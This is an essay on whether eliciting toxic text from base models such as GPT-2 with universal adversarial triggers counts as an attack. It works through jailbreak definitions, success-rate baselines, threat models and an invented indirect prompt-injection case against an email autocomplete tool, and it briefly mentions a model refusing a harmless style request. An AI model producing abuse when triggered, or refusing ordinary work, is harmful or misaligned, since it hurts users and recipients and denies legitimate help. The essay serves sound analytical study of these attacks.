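# Is Eliciting Toxic Text from a Base Language Model an Attack?

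## Base models, models trained to refuse, and the argument in dispute

A language model is a program that takes the opening of a passage and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software writes new text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a large collection of text, called a corpus. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a base model trained on a corpus of about 40 gigabytes of English web pages. The models behind chatbots also began as base models, but their developers trained them further to follow instructions and to decline harmful requests. A model trained to decline harmful requests is called a refusal-trained model.

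The difference affects how one interprets an early experiment on GPT-2. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found short nonsense strings that made GPT-2 write racist passages, and they called this an attack. One can object that GPT-2 had no safety behaviour to break. It learned from web pages, some of them racist, and perhaps the strings only selected a kind of text it had learned to imitate. The dispute is partly about the word "attack" and partly about whether the experiment is evidence of a defect in the model or only of what the web contains.

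### What next-token training rewards

Training works by penalty. The training program takes a passage of n tokens from the corpus, looks up the probability that the model gave to each token in view of the tokens before it, and adds up the negative logarithms:

loss = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for a token to which it gave 0.01. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to slightly reduce the loss on that passage, and repeats this across the corpus. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to what somebody wrote, whether or not the text is true, polite or harmful.

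Next-token training penalises a model for writing either less or more abuse than its corpus contains. Suppose a phrase appears many times in a corpus, and abuse follows it 4% of the time. A model that gives abuse a probability of 0.04 after that phrase has an average loss of about 0.17 on the choice between abuse and everything else. A model that gives abuse a probability of 0.0001 has an average loss of about 0.37, because its loss on each of the rare abusive passages is very large. With a probability of 0.5, the average loss is 0.69. In general, the average loss is the unpredictability of the corpus, which no model can reduce, plus the gap between the model's probabilities and the corpus frequencies, which is zero only when the two match.

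A real model only approximates this ideal. Its learned distribution, the probabilities it assigns to every continuation of every opening, also covers openings that never appear in the corpus. The training loss doesn't directly measure the model's behaviour on those openings, so its behaviour there is a by-product of what it learned from the corpus.

GPT-2's training corpus contained abuse. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, scored it with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector whose makers define toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. About 4.3% of the documents scored as more likely toxic than not, which would be roughly 340,000 of some 8 million, even though OpenAI had already excluded links from a list of offensive forums. Such detectors rely heavily on swearwords and tend to overrate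 the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English. But the researchers agreed with the detector on 88% of a sample of 100 documents from an open replica of the corpus, so the figure is probably of the right order of magnitude.

### What instruction and preference training add

Base models make poor assistants. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) points out that they do not follow plain requests, such as one for a sorting function in Python, probably because web text contains few instructions with answers attached. They also reproduce the toxicity and profanity of their training data. Instruction tuning addresses the first problem by training the model further on tasks described as instructions. Preference training then moves the model towards outputs that human annotators prefer and away from those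 they dislike, and most of the discouragement of harmful output happens at this stage. *SPIRIT* (2025), a paper on speech models, describes this sequence and gives its aim as conformity to human intentions and to "predefined safety constraints". Next-token training had no such aim, because its only target was the corpus. By the time of this further training, the developer has decided, at least roughly, what the model must not produce.

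Suppose the prompt is "Write an insulting note to a classmate about her accent." A base model treats this as the start of some document and might continue it as a scene from a children's novel: "…the older girls told Maya, or find another table. Maya put the pencil down." This continuation neither follows the request nor refuses it. On another run, the same model might write the insult, because the web also contains such notes. A model trained to refuse might answer, "I won't write something that mocks her accent. If the two of you have fallen out, I can help with a message to clear the air."

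*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a request for help making explosives, which instruction-tuned models decline and base models might not. But base models also decline some harmful requests, and instruction-tuned models comply with some. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a widely available instruction-tuned model, complied with about 70% of a set of harmful requests. Models can also refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) records a model called SafeLM turning down a request on the grounds that a Shakespearean style was inappropriate for a trip to Japan.

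### Triggers, jailbreaks and success rates

A trigger is a short token sequence, found by search, that pushes a model towards a chosen kind of output regardless of the text around the trigger. The strings that Wallace and colleagues found for GPT-2 are triggers.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. *Jailbroken* (2023) limits its definition to "safety-trained" models and the behaviours they have learned to avoid. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) uses a similar test, in which the model must refuse the plain request but give the harmful answer to the altered one. By these definitions, nobody can jailbreak GPT-2, because it wasn't trained to refuse. But a jailbreak may be only one kind of attack, so the definitions alone don't settle whether one can attack GPT-2.

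Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield the output the attacker wanted. Judges differ on which attempts those are. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares several automated judges on the same 520 responses from Llama 3, a refusal-trained model from Meta. One classifier labeled 1.9% of the responses as successful attacks and another labeled 7.7%, while the human label was positive for 5.0%. The second classifier's figure was higher partly because it wrongly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

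A success rate also needs something to stand against. The baseline rate is the share of outputs that are harmful when nobody applies an attack, and the lift is the attack success rate minus the baseline rate, in percentage points. The choice of baseline can change the lift enormously, as a case from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, illustrates. They re-examined an evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods. For Llama 2 7B Chat, an earlier Meta model, the evaluators had reported a baseline rate of 31%, taking one response to each plain request, and a success rate of 88% for the strongest jailbreak, which had about 50 tries at each request. That is a lift of 57 points. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave the plain requests 50 tries each, with no jailbreak and with the sampling set to be unusually random. This time 83% of the requests got through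 at least once, and the lift shrinks to about 5 points. (The two studies used different judges, so the 5 is approximate.)

The 31% figure is also questionable because some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous. One was about how adult websites charge for subscriptions, and answering it seems unlikely to break any provider's policy.

The significance of a trigger also depends on how often the base model writes toxic text without it. If a trigger leads to toxic text in half of the samples, the result is striking when the rate is otherwise 1%, but much less interesting when it is already 40%.

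### The objection

The objection to calling the GPT-2 result an attack is as follows. The wording is a reconstruction, not any particular author's.

1. An attack is an input that makes a system violate its specification, that is, a statement of what the system must or must not do.
2. A base model's only specification is to match its corpus.
3. The corpus contains toxic text.
4. So a prompt that elicits toxic text from a base model makes it violate nothing, and the prompt is not an attack.

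Premise 1 fits the way researchers talk about jailbreaks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes jailbreaks as exploiting a gap between intended safety policies and what models do. Where a policy governs the system, Chouldechova and colleagues count as success whatever an expert would rule a violation of that policy. But Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave, and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only 5 developed their own. If an attack requires a clearly stated specification, then a good deal of published work on refusal-trained models has the same problem as the GPT-2 experiment. The specification must also be one that somebody has reason to hold the system to. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure,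 which is precise but has nothing to do with safety.

Premise 2 is plausible for GPT-2, which Carlini and colleagues list as a model with neither chat training nor alignment. It is less secure for base models in general, because developers can put safety behaviour into the corpus. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrites harmful web text as dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data*, two versions of a method that adds safety reflections during pretraining cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 9.9% to 2.9% and 1.0%, before any fine-tuning. Refusals can also get into a corpus by accident. Commenters on the post *Base LLMs refuse too* attribute the refusals of recent base models partly to ChatGPT text in the training data. The loss only measures how well each model matches its corpus, so a defender of premise 2 can say that the models still have this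 one specification and only the corpus has changed. But a developer who edits a corpus to change the model's behaviour clearly wants more than a faithful copy of the web. OpenAI's exclusion of offensive forums was a small edit of this kind.

Premise 3 is the best supported of the three. Even if half of the documents the detector flagged were not toxic, GPT-2's corpus would still contain well over 100,000 toxic ones.

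The argument is weakest in the step from its premises to its conclusion. Matching a corpus means matching its proportions, so the presence of some toxic text in the corpus does not justify toxic text after every opening. In the example above, where abuse follows a phrase 4% of the time, a model that wrote abuse half the time would fail by the standard of premise 2. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the trigger elicits toxic text about as often as the corpus warrants after that string. This is hard to check for nonsense triggers, because a string that never occurs in the corpus has no recorded continuations, and someone has to decide what a faithful continuation would be.

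### Three replies

The malfunction reply, which is based on that gap, is that a trigger may disrupt the model instead of selecting from what it learned, so that the output does not faithfully imitate anything. If so, the trigger makes even a base model violate its specification, and the objection fails by its own standard. But if the trigger contains recognisable traces of the pages on which racist text appears, a racist continuation may be what a good predictor should produce, and this reply does not defeat the objection. Only experiments can show which is true, and the answer may differ between triggers.

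The product reply is that although the model did nothing wrong, its output can violate the specification of the product that uses it. Wallace and colleagues had applications such as machine translation and autocomplete keyboards in mind. A keyboard maker does not want its product to suggest racist sentences, whatever the model inside it learned to imitate. When Carlini and colleagues define a harmful output, they likewise assume a model that is "never supposed to" generate toxic text. Next-token training contains no such rule, so somebody outside the model has to supply it.

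This reply depends on a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they control, what they want and who is harmed. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who works on the model directly, from a malicious third party, whose text reaches a model that an honest user is running. The distinction matters a great deal for a base model. Someone who types a trigger into their own copy of GPT-2 and reads the result has harmed hardly anyone, and could have found similar text with a search engine. Slipping the same trigger into text that a stranger's software will process is much more like an attack. The strength of the reply therefore depends on the evidence that people built such software on base models and that outsiders could reach its input.

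According to the worst-case reply, the search is useful whether or not it is called an attack, because a model's failures are worth knowing about even if no attacker exists. Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for studying adversarial inputs: to prepare for real adversaries, and to learn how a system behaves at its worst. For example, engineers may want to know how a self-driving car copes with the worst possible scene even if nobody is trying to make it crash. Wallace and colleagues offered triggers as a tool for analysis as well as attack. They tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence changed 99.43% of one model's correct "follows" answers to "contradicts". They connected such trigger words with known biases in the training data.

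It is less obvious what we can learn about GPT-2 from its worst case. A search can show that some string produces racist text, but not how often an ordinary user would see such text. A base model also produces some toxic text without a trigger, so a trigger is informative mainly to the extent that it elicits something ordinary sampling would have missed.

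## What different definitions count as an attack

The objection's first premise is that an attack makes a system violate its specification. Some researchers instead define an attack by the mistake it causes, others by how the attacker found the input, and others by the refusal it overcomes. Whether the GPT-2 triggers count as attacks depends on the definition, and often also on who is running the model and why.

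### An input that causes a mistake

The mistake definition comes from work on image classifiers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace much of this work to an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues. Szegedy's group took images that a classifier labelled correctly, changed the pixels slightly, and got different labels, although people could usually see no difference. Later papers turned this into a standard problem, in which the attacker looks for the change δ that

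maximises L(x + δ, y), where the size of δ is less than ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, L is the model's loss and ε is a limit on the size of the change. The attack succeeds if the model gives the changed image any label other than y.

Gilmer and colleagues prefer a broader definition, taken from Goodfellow and colleagues, in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. The attacker need not start from an existing image or keep the change small, so a conspicuous string of nonsense could qualify. But like the narrower definition, this one applies only if the model makes a mistake, which means there must be a right answer.

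Wallace and colleagues also describe adversarial attacks as attempts to cause errors, and most of their experiments had right answers. For example, people had already labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The search looks for a trigger, t_adv, that

minimises the average of L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) over many inputs t

where f is the model and ỹ is the answer the attacker wants. The correct answer appears nowhere in this formula. If the inputs are positive reviews and ỹ is "negative", a successful trigger causes mistakes, but only because of the labels that people gave the reviews beforehand. For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues replaced ỹ with a collection of racist texts and searched for a trigger that made similar content likely. The search procedure hardly changed, but there was no longer a label to make the result wrong. This is how a method for causing errors came to be used on GPT-2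 without anyone having to say what the error was.

One could take the corpus as the standard of correctness instead, which is what the malfunction reply does.

### An input optimised for an unwanted outcome

Carlini and colleagues study general-purpose models, which can fail in more ways than "misclassification". They call their inputs adversarial because a search "specifically optimized" them to produce "some targeted and unwanted outcome". The GPT-2 triggers clearly meet two of these conditions, since a program optimised them to produce racist text. It is harder to say whether that text was unwanted, because this depends on there being someone who did not want it.

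For toxic text, the definition has a formula. Gen(X) is the text that the model writes after the prompt X, and isToxic is a test of that text, which in these experiments only checks for a chosen word or phrase. The prompt X causes harm if isToxic(Gen(X)) is true. If the model samples its output at random, the condition becomes

Pr[isToxic(Gen(X))] > ε

for some chosen probability ε. The formula comes with the stipulation, mentioned earlier, that the model is "never supposed to generate" text that fails the test. If a developer has trained a model against toxic output, this is a fair description of what the developer wanted. For GPT-2, however, the stipulation simply denies the objection's second premise, that a base model's only specification is to match its corpus. The definition therefore can't show that eliciting toxic text from GPT-2 is an attack. It gives that result only to someone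 who has already assumed the disputed specification.

Carlini and colleagues explain base models much as the objector does, attributing their toxicity to "faithfully modeling the distribution of Internet text". They still included GPT-2 among the three models they attacked. This is reasonable if the aim is to test how powerful a search method is, because a method that fails on an undefended model is unlikely to be much use elsewhere. But success on GPT-2 is then evidence about the search method and doesn't establish any fault in GPT-2.

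The threshold ε is also hard to set for base models. Suppose a base model writes toxic text in 4% of its samples after an innocuous prompt. If ε is 1%, that prompt "causes harm" by the formula. A low threshold makes sense for a model that should never write such text, but for a base model the threshold has to be above the baseline rate, which someone has to measure first. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by turning off random sampling, so each prompt had only one output.

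### A breach of objectives or restrictions

The March 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks partly by what the attacker is trying to violate (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Two of its categories could apply to toxic text. In an integrity violation, the attacker forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that serves the attacker. In misuse enablement, the attacker gets around the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use. The examples given of such restrictions are preference training for safety and system prompts, which are instructions a developer places before the user's text. The taxonomy excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy.

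Both categories require an objective or a restriction that exists before the attack. Attackers can target a model's safety training to recover what it suppressed, as Vassilev and colleagues note, but GPT-2 had no safety training.

However, the same taxonomy lists universal adversarial triggers, the name Wallace and colleagues give their triggers, among the techniques for enabling misuse. It describes them as strings that produce "the desired affirmative response" whatever the rest of the prompt contains. That description fits a chatbot that might otherwise decline, but GPT-2 neither agrees to requests nor declines them. The entry therefore shows that the search technique can be used in an attack, but doesn't settle whether every use of it is one.

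Whether eliciting toxic text is an attack also depends on whose objectives count. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) treats harmlessness as a test relative to a system's design objectives. If a developer trains a model to tell people that elephants can fly, the model is working as designed when it tells a user so. An uncomfortable consequence of letting the developer set the standard is that a model trained to imitate web pages, including abusive ones, is also working as designed when it imitates an abusive page.

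Villa and colleagues also distinguish safety problems from security problems. If no attacker has interfered with the training data, the prompt or any other part of the process, a harmful output is a safety problem. So when GPT-2 writes abuse after an ordinary prompt, this can be a serious product defect even though nobody attacked the model. The relevant objectives may also belong to someone other than the people who trained the model. For example, if a company builds a writing tool on GPT-2, an attacker can make the tool fail at the company's objectives.

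### A refusal that an altered prompt overcomes

*Addition by Subtraction* gives the jailbreak definition as a formula. Let x be a harmful request, x′ an altered version of it, and U the set of unsafe responses that the model is expected to refuse to give. The altered prompt is a jailbreak if

f(x) ∉ U and f(x′) ∈ U

where f(x) is the model's response to x. For example, the model declines to explain how to rob a bank, but explains it after the attacker rewrites the request.

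For GPT-2 the set U is empty, since nobody expected it to refuse anything. If U is instead all toxic text, the formula's two conditions can both hold without a harmful request or a refusal. For example, GPT-2 might continue an innocent sentence with a remark about football, but continue it with abuse when a trigger precedes it. The explanation in *Addition by Subtraction* is stricter than the formula, because it requires x to be harmful and the response to x to be a refusal. Without those requirements, the formula only compares outputs before and after a change to a single prompt, similar to a measurement of lift.

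The formula also treats f as always giving the same response to the same prompt. But the repeated tries on Llama 2 7B Chat suggest that a model can refuse a plain request on one try and comply on another. Even for a model that developers trained to refuse, deciding whether an altered prompt has "overcome" a refusal then means comparing how often the model refuses the plain and altered prompts.

### Who the attacker is and who gets hurt

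Two of these definitions, those based on unwanted outcomes and on breached objectives, can't be applied without knowing who is involved. The people harmed differ between Carlini and colleagues' malicious user, their malicious third party, and worst-case testing.

A malicious user both writes the prompt and reads the answer. The usual example is someone who gets bomb-making instructions from a chatbot. The victims are the people the user goes on to harm, not the user, and the developer may suffer too because its product helped. With GPT-2, a malicious user gains only a paragraph of racist text that was easy to get elsewhere, and nobody is hurt until the user publishes it or sends it to someone.

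A malicious third party can alter text that someone else's software passes to a model. Vassilev and colleagues call the modern version of this attack indirect prompt injection and note that the person harmed is often the system's main user.

In an invented example, Dana's email program has an autocomplete feature that runs on a base model. To suggest the next sentence of a reply, the program gives the model the message she received, followed by what she has typed so far. Someone sends her a message that contains a trigger. Dana types "Thanks for", and the program suggests a racist sentence. She asked for nothing harmful and doesn't know why it appeared. If she notices the suggestion, she deletes it and perhaps stops using the program. If she accepts it in a hurry, her colleagues receive a racist message with her name on it. This harms Dana and her colleagues, and the company that sold the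 program has to explain what happened.

Worst-case testing involves no real attacker, and the test itself harms nobody. Carlini and colleagues describe their experiments mainly as this kind of testing, but they add that their attacks would probably also work for real adversaries, including an adversary who writes text that an honest user then copies into a prompt.

Honest users can also get hurt without any attacker. To show that failures of text-generating systems can be harmful, Wallace and colleagues cite an arrest that followed a Facebook translation error, which turned "good morning" into "attack them". No trigger was involved. The case is good evidence that bad output can hurt an innocent person, but not that attackers are likely to cause such output.

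### Testing the third-party case

Dana's case is the best candidate for a real attack on a base model, but would anyone carry it out? Gilmer and colleagues asked this about the literature on defending image classifiers and found that most of its security scenarios were unrealistic. In a common example, an attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. But an attacker who wanted cars to miss the sign could knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. If an attacker has an easier route to the same goal, we can probably learn little about security from the scenario.

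Dana's attacker also has easier options. Sending her a racist message would offend her, though it wouldn't put racist words into her reply. To do that, the attacker could fill the message with ordinary racist prose, which a base model would probably continue with more of the same. This is like knocking over the sign. A nonsense trigger is better only if something would stop the prose, such as a filter that looks for abuse in incoming mail, or Dana's unwillingness to reply to such a message.

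Gilmer and colleagues also ask what the attacker can submit. In some settings the attacker can submit anything, while in others the input must look ordinary to a human observer or carry particular content. In the most restrictive settings, the attacker may only make changes that nobody could detect, but they found no convincing real example of this. A researcher with a private copy of GPT-2 can submit anything. Dana's attacker controls the incoming message but not her draft, and she may well read the message. A string of nonsense would look odd to her, even if its purpose weren't obvious. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their GPT-2 triggers are nonsensical and suggest that future work look for grammatical ones, partly because those would be stealthier.

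The attacker also has to get the trigger into the right place. Wallace and colleagues put theirs before the user's text, which is where an incoming message would be in Dana's program. But if a keyboard uses only what its owner types, an outsider can't insert a trigger unless the owner pastes in text from elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack is much easier when the attacker controls the tokens immediately before the model's output, but in Dana's case those tokens are her own.

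How serious an attack is also depends on what happens to the output. Gilmer and colleagues describe a television advertisement with a hidden command that makes a voice assistant buy something. They note that this only works if the device doesn't confirm the purchase aloud, because otherwise the owner would hear. Similarly, an attack is much more serious when a program answers messages automatically than when it displays a suggestion that Dana can reject.

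A defender could block a known trigger, since it is a fixed string. This would help, but probably not for long, because Wallace and colleagues found several effective triggers when they restarted their searches from different random points.

Finally, the attacker might not need a trigger. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model will get an ordinary input wrong. If a base model often writes abuse anyway, an attacker who wants to embarrass the company can wait and take a screenshot. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with the others about how much weight to give ordinary errors. He argues that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. This is a good argument for taking triggers seriously, because a string that works after being copied from a web page is more useful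 to an attacker than the same amount of abuse scattered unpredictably over ordinary prompts.

The third-party case seems realistic for the fairly narrow class of products that feed outsiders' text to a base model and send out the result with little human checking. Gilmer and colleagues recommend that security papers motivate their definition of an attack with at least one real system. Wallace and colleagues name only kinds of products, and the case would be stronger if they named a specific product that ran on GPT-2.

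### Verdicts in four situations

The table applies each definition to four situations. In the first two, someone uses a trigger that a search has found. In the last, the user writes an ordinary prompt, such as the opening of a racist pamphlet.

| Definition of an attack | Researcher runs a trigger on a private copy of GPT-2 | Third party plants a trigger in the input of a GPT-2 product | User jailbreaks a chatbot | User prompts a base model for abuse they want |
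|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes a mistake | Only if the output departs from what the corpus warrants | Yes, by the product's purpose | Yes | No |
| Optimised for an unwanted outcome | Only if one assumes that GPT-2 must not write toxic text | Yes | Yes, if someone optimised the prompt | No |
| Breaches objectives or restrictions | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overcomes a refusal | No | No | Yes | No |

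The chatbot jailbreak is the easiest case. The developer trained the chatbot to decline certain requests, so compliance is a mistake. The jailbreak also gets around a technical restriction, and it fits the refusal definition exactly. The only doubt is whether the prompt counts as optimised. Carlini and colleagues contrast their own optimised inputs with "social-engineering" prompts, such as one that asks a model to play a racist film character. If "optimised" means that a program searched for the prompt, the definition excludes handwritten jailbreaks, although Carlini and colleagues call those attacks too. It seems better to read the word loosely and include any prompt that someone has deliberately worked on to get the result.

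A user who wants abusive text from a base model isn't attacking anything under any of the definitions. The model makes no mistake, because a good predictor continues a racist pamphlet with more of the same. Nobody searched for the prompt, and the only person present wants the outcome. The user has no refusal to overcome and no technical restriction to get around. Terms of use that forbid abusive content wouldn't count as such a restriction, because Vassilev and colleagues mean defences in the system. The user may still do a great deal of harm by posting the text, but that would be an attack on the people it insults, with the model as a tool.

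Most of the verdicts change when a third party is involved. Dana's program is supposed to predict what Dana would write, and she wouldn't write a racist sentence, so the suggestion is a mistake even if the underlying model has continued the text exactly as its training corpus warrants. The attacker optimised the input, and neither Dana nor the company wants the outcome. The suggestion is also an integrity violation, even without a written company policy, because inserting racist sentences into business email is a failure by any plausible objective. It isn't a jailbreak, because Dana made no harmful request and the model refused nothing. The case for calling it an attack doesn't depend on the trigger being a nonsense string, since ordinary racist prose, though not optimised in the strict sense, would still cause a mistake and breach the program's objectives.

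The remaining case, a researcher working alone with GPT-2, is the closest to the published experiment. There was no refusal, so eliciting the text isn't a jailbreak. If the researcher's own objectives count, it isn't a breach either, because the researcher runs the copy, has placed no restrictions on it and wants the racist output. If OpenAI's objectives still apply to the copy, the answer depends on whether the output is a mistake, since the training objective was prediction, and on any limits OpenAI stated for the model's use. Under the optimisation definition, whether this is an attack depends entirely on the stipulation that GPT-2 must not write toxic text.

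The researcher's case differs from that of the user with the pamphlet mainly in the prompt. If the trigger works because the model treats it as a garbled version of a racist opening, the two cases are nearly the same, and it would be odd to call only one of them an attack. Otherwise, the malfunction reply could still distinguish them.

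## How much toxic text base models write with no attacker

To calculate a trigger's lift, we need to know how often the model writes toxic text without it. Gehman and colleagues measured this for GPT-2 and several other models in 2020, a year after Wallace and colleagues published their triggers. Many later studies reused Gehman and colleagues' prompts and scoring method, so the 2020 results are the usual historical baseline. But the headline figures describe batches of 25 samples rather than single samples, and they depend heavily on the choice of prompts and on an imperfect detector.

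### The 2020 measurements

Gehman and colleagues compared five models. GPT-1 was trained on books and GPT-2 on web pages. GPT-3 is a successor more than a thousand times the size of the GPT-2 version they tested. The other two were both CTRL, a model that takes a code for the kind of text wanted, run once with a code for web text and once with a code for Wikipedia. Each model wrote up to 20 tokens at a time, roughly a sentence. Perspective API then estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the text was toxic, and Gehman and colleagues counted 0.5 or more as toxic.

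In one test, Gehman and colleagues gave five models no prompt beyond a token that signals the start of a text. They collected 10,000 samples from each model, repeatedly drew smaller sets from this pool, and averaged the highest toxicity score in each set. They call this average the expected maximum toxicity. For GPT-2 it was 0.65 in sets of 100, which means that the most toxic sample in a set scored 0.65 on average, not that 65% of the samples were toxic. All five models exceeded 0.5 within 100 samples, and most exceeded 0.9 within 1,000.

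The other test in RealToxicityPrompts used the first halves of 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training corpus, as prompts. The models wrote 25 continuations of each. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts and 88% of the toxic ones. With no prompt, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 33%.

The other models' figures after non-toxic prompts were similar, ranging from 44% for CTRL with the Wikipedia code to 60% for GPT-1, with GPT-3 at 50%. Model size seems to have made little difference to prompted toxicity. A larger GPT-2 matched the small one on prompted text, although its unprompted figure was higher, at 45%.

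### From 25 samples to one

An attack success rate usually counts single attempts, so one can't subtract a figure for batches of 25 from it. If each sample is toxic with probability p, and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one toxic sample in 25 is

1 − (1 − p)²⁵

Setting this equal to 0.33 gives p = 1 − 0.67^(1/25) ≈ 0.016, so GPT-2 wrote toxic text in about 1.6% of its unprompted samples. Independence is a safe assumption because each sample starts afresh from the same token.

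For the non-toxic prompts, the same calculation gives 2.6%, which is a lower bound on the average rate because some prompts are much riskier than others. Suppose half of the prompts lead to toxic text 0.5% of the time and the other half 7% of the time. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 is then about 12% for the safer prompts and 84% for the riskier ones. These average to 48%, as in the experiment, but the average rate per sample is 3.75%. The more the prompts differ, the further the true average can be above 2.6%. For toxic prompts, the lower bound is 8.1%.

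These rates also depend on how the software samples tokens. Gehman and colleagues used a common setting that samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability at each step. This excludes many rare words, so the rates don't exactly describe GPT-2's learned distribution. Longer samples also have more chances to include something toxic. A fair measurement of lift needs a baseline with the same sampling setting and sample length as the trigger experiment.

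### How much depends on the prompt

Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so Gehman and colleagues deliberately oversampled them, taking 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. About half of the full sentences therefore scored as toxic, but only 21,744 of the first halves, which were used as prompts, did. At least a third of the 77,272 "non-toxic" prompts are therefore harmless beginnings of sentences that ended in something toxic. Such beginnings are much less common in ordinary emails, so GPT-2 would probably write less abuse when continuing an email than it did in this test.

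Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led every model to write text that scored at least 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or stop partway through a stock phrase, such as "full of", which people often complete with a swearword. Park and Rudzicz later ran GPT-2 on these prompts and found that 38.9% of its continuations were toxic (*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, 2022).

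GPT-2's baseline rate can be 1.6% or nearly 40%, depending on what comes before the sample. Picking the worst 1,225 of 100,000 prompts is a crude kind of search, though nobody optimised the wording. The objection to calling such prompts attacks seems right for the unfinished stock phrases, because a good predictor should expect a swearword next. A nonsense string has no such familiar ending, so these prompts do little to explain why a nonsense trigger works.

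The preceding text also mattered for CTRL. With the Wikipedia code and no prompt, its samples were clearly less toxic than those of the other models. After non-toxic prompts, however, its figure was 44%, close to the 50% it had with the web code. Gehman and colleagues found this surprising because, they wrote, the model had learned only from Wikipedia. But they also describe CTRL as a model that learned from web text and books too, with the code selecting one style, so it is less surprising that half a sentence of web text could outweigh the code.

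### Where the toxicity comes from

The obvious explanation is that the models learned toxic text from their corpora. In GPT-2's corpus, 4.3% of the documents scored as toxic, compared with 2.1% in the open replica. Gehman and colleagues also scored 100,000 sentences from GPT-1's collection of books, and 9.1% were toxic, which fits with GPT-1 being the worst of the five models.

Oddly, GPT-2's corpus scored twice as high as the replica, even though OpenAI had excluded offensive forums. The detector's other labels are another reason to be cautious about that score. Perspective API has eight labels, ranging from flirtation to threats, and each applied to between 4.1% and 5.0% of documents in GPT-2's corpus. In the replica, the shares ranged from 1.4% to 7.9%. Perhaps some documents in GPT-2's corpus, such as garbled pages, scored high on every label. If so, the replica's 2.1% may be a better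 guide to how much toxic text GPT-2 learned from.

The corpus contained racist pages. OpenAI's corpus came without web addresses, but Gehman and colleagues traced the documents that also appear in the replica. At least 63,000 of these had been shared in communities that Reddit banned or restricted, including about 4,000 from a banned forum called WhiteRights. GPT-2 had therefore been trained on the kind of racist text that Wallace and colleagues elicited.

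GPT-2's unprompted rate of 1.6% isn't directly comparable with the 4.3% and 2.1% in the corpora, because the model's figure is for 20 tokens and the corpus figures are for whole documents. A toxic document can begin with several harmless sentences, so these figures don't show whether the model writes toxic text in the same proportion as the corpora.

Better evidence comes from changing the training data. Gehman and colleagues continued the next-token training of two copies of GPT-2, one on about 150,000 of the least toxic documents in the replica and the other on about as many of the most toxic. The table gives the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 samples, with the implied rate per sample in brackets.

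| Starting point | Original GPT-2 | After non-toxic documents | After toxic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.33 (1.6%) | 0.09 (0.4%) | 0.93 (10%) |
| Non-toxic prompts | 0.48 (at least 2.6%) | 0.23 (at least 1.0%) | 0.77 (at least 5.7%) |
| Toxic prompts | 0.88 (at least 8.1%) | 0.59 (at least 3.5%) | 0.96 (at least 12%) |

The unprompted rate fell to about a quarter of its original value after training on non-toxic documents and rose about sixfold after training on toxic ones. The extra training did little damage to the models overall. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose only from 18.0 to about 18.5 for both copies on web text they hadn't seen. But toxic prompts still often led to toxic text after training on non-toxic documents, so that training had not erased what GPT-2 learned before. Park and Rudzicz got a similar result on the 1,225 hardest prompts.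 Further training on the least toxic 2% of the documents they sampled cut GPT-2's toxic continuations from 38.9% to 16.5%, and training on the least toxic 5%, which provided more text, cut them to 11.2%.

In both experiments, GPT-2 had already learned from its original corpus. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models from scratch, using the design of OLMo-1B, an open model. They used the same amount of text from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, each time and added different amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. On a sample of Gehman and colleagues' prompts, the base model's toxicity score was 31 out of 100 with no 4chan text and 46 when 4chan made up 10% of the corpus.

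These experiments are strong evidence that base models learn toxicity from their data and produce it without any trigger. This supports much of the objection's account of GPT-2, but it doesn't establish that a particular trigger works the same way. Even if a nonsense trigger causes a malfunction, GPT-2 must have learned the racist words somewhere, and removing racist pages from the corpus would probably make the trigger less effective. So we can't determine by changing the corpus whether a trigger disrupts the model or selects learned text.

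### How far to trust the scores

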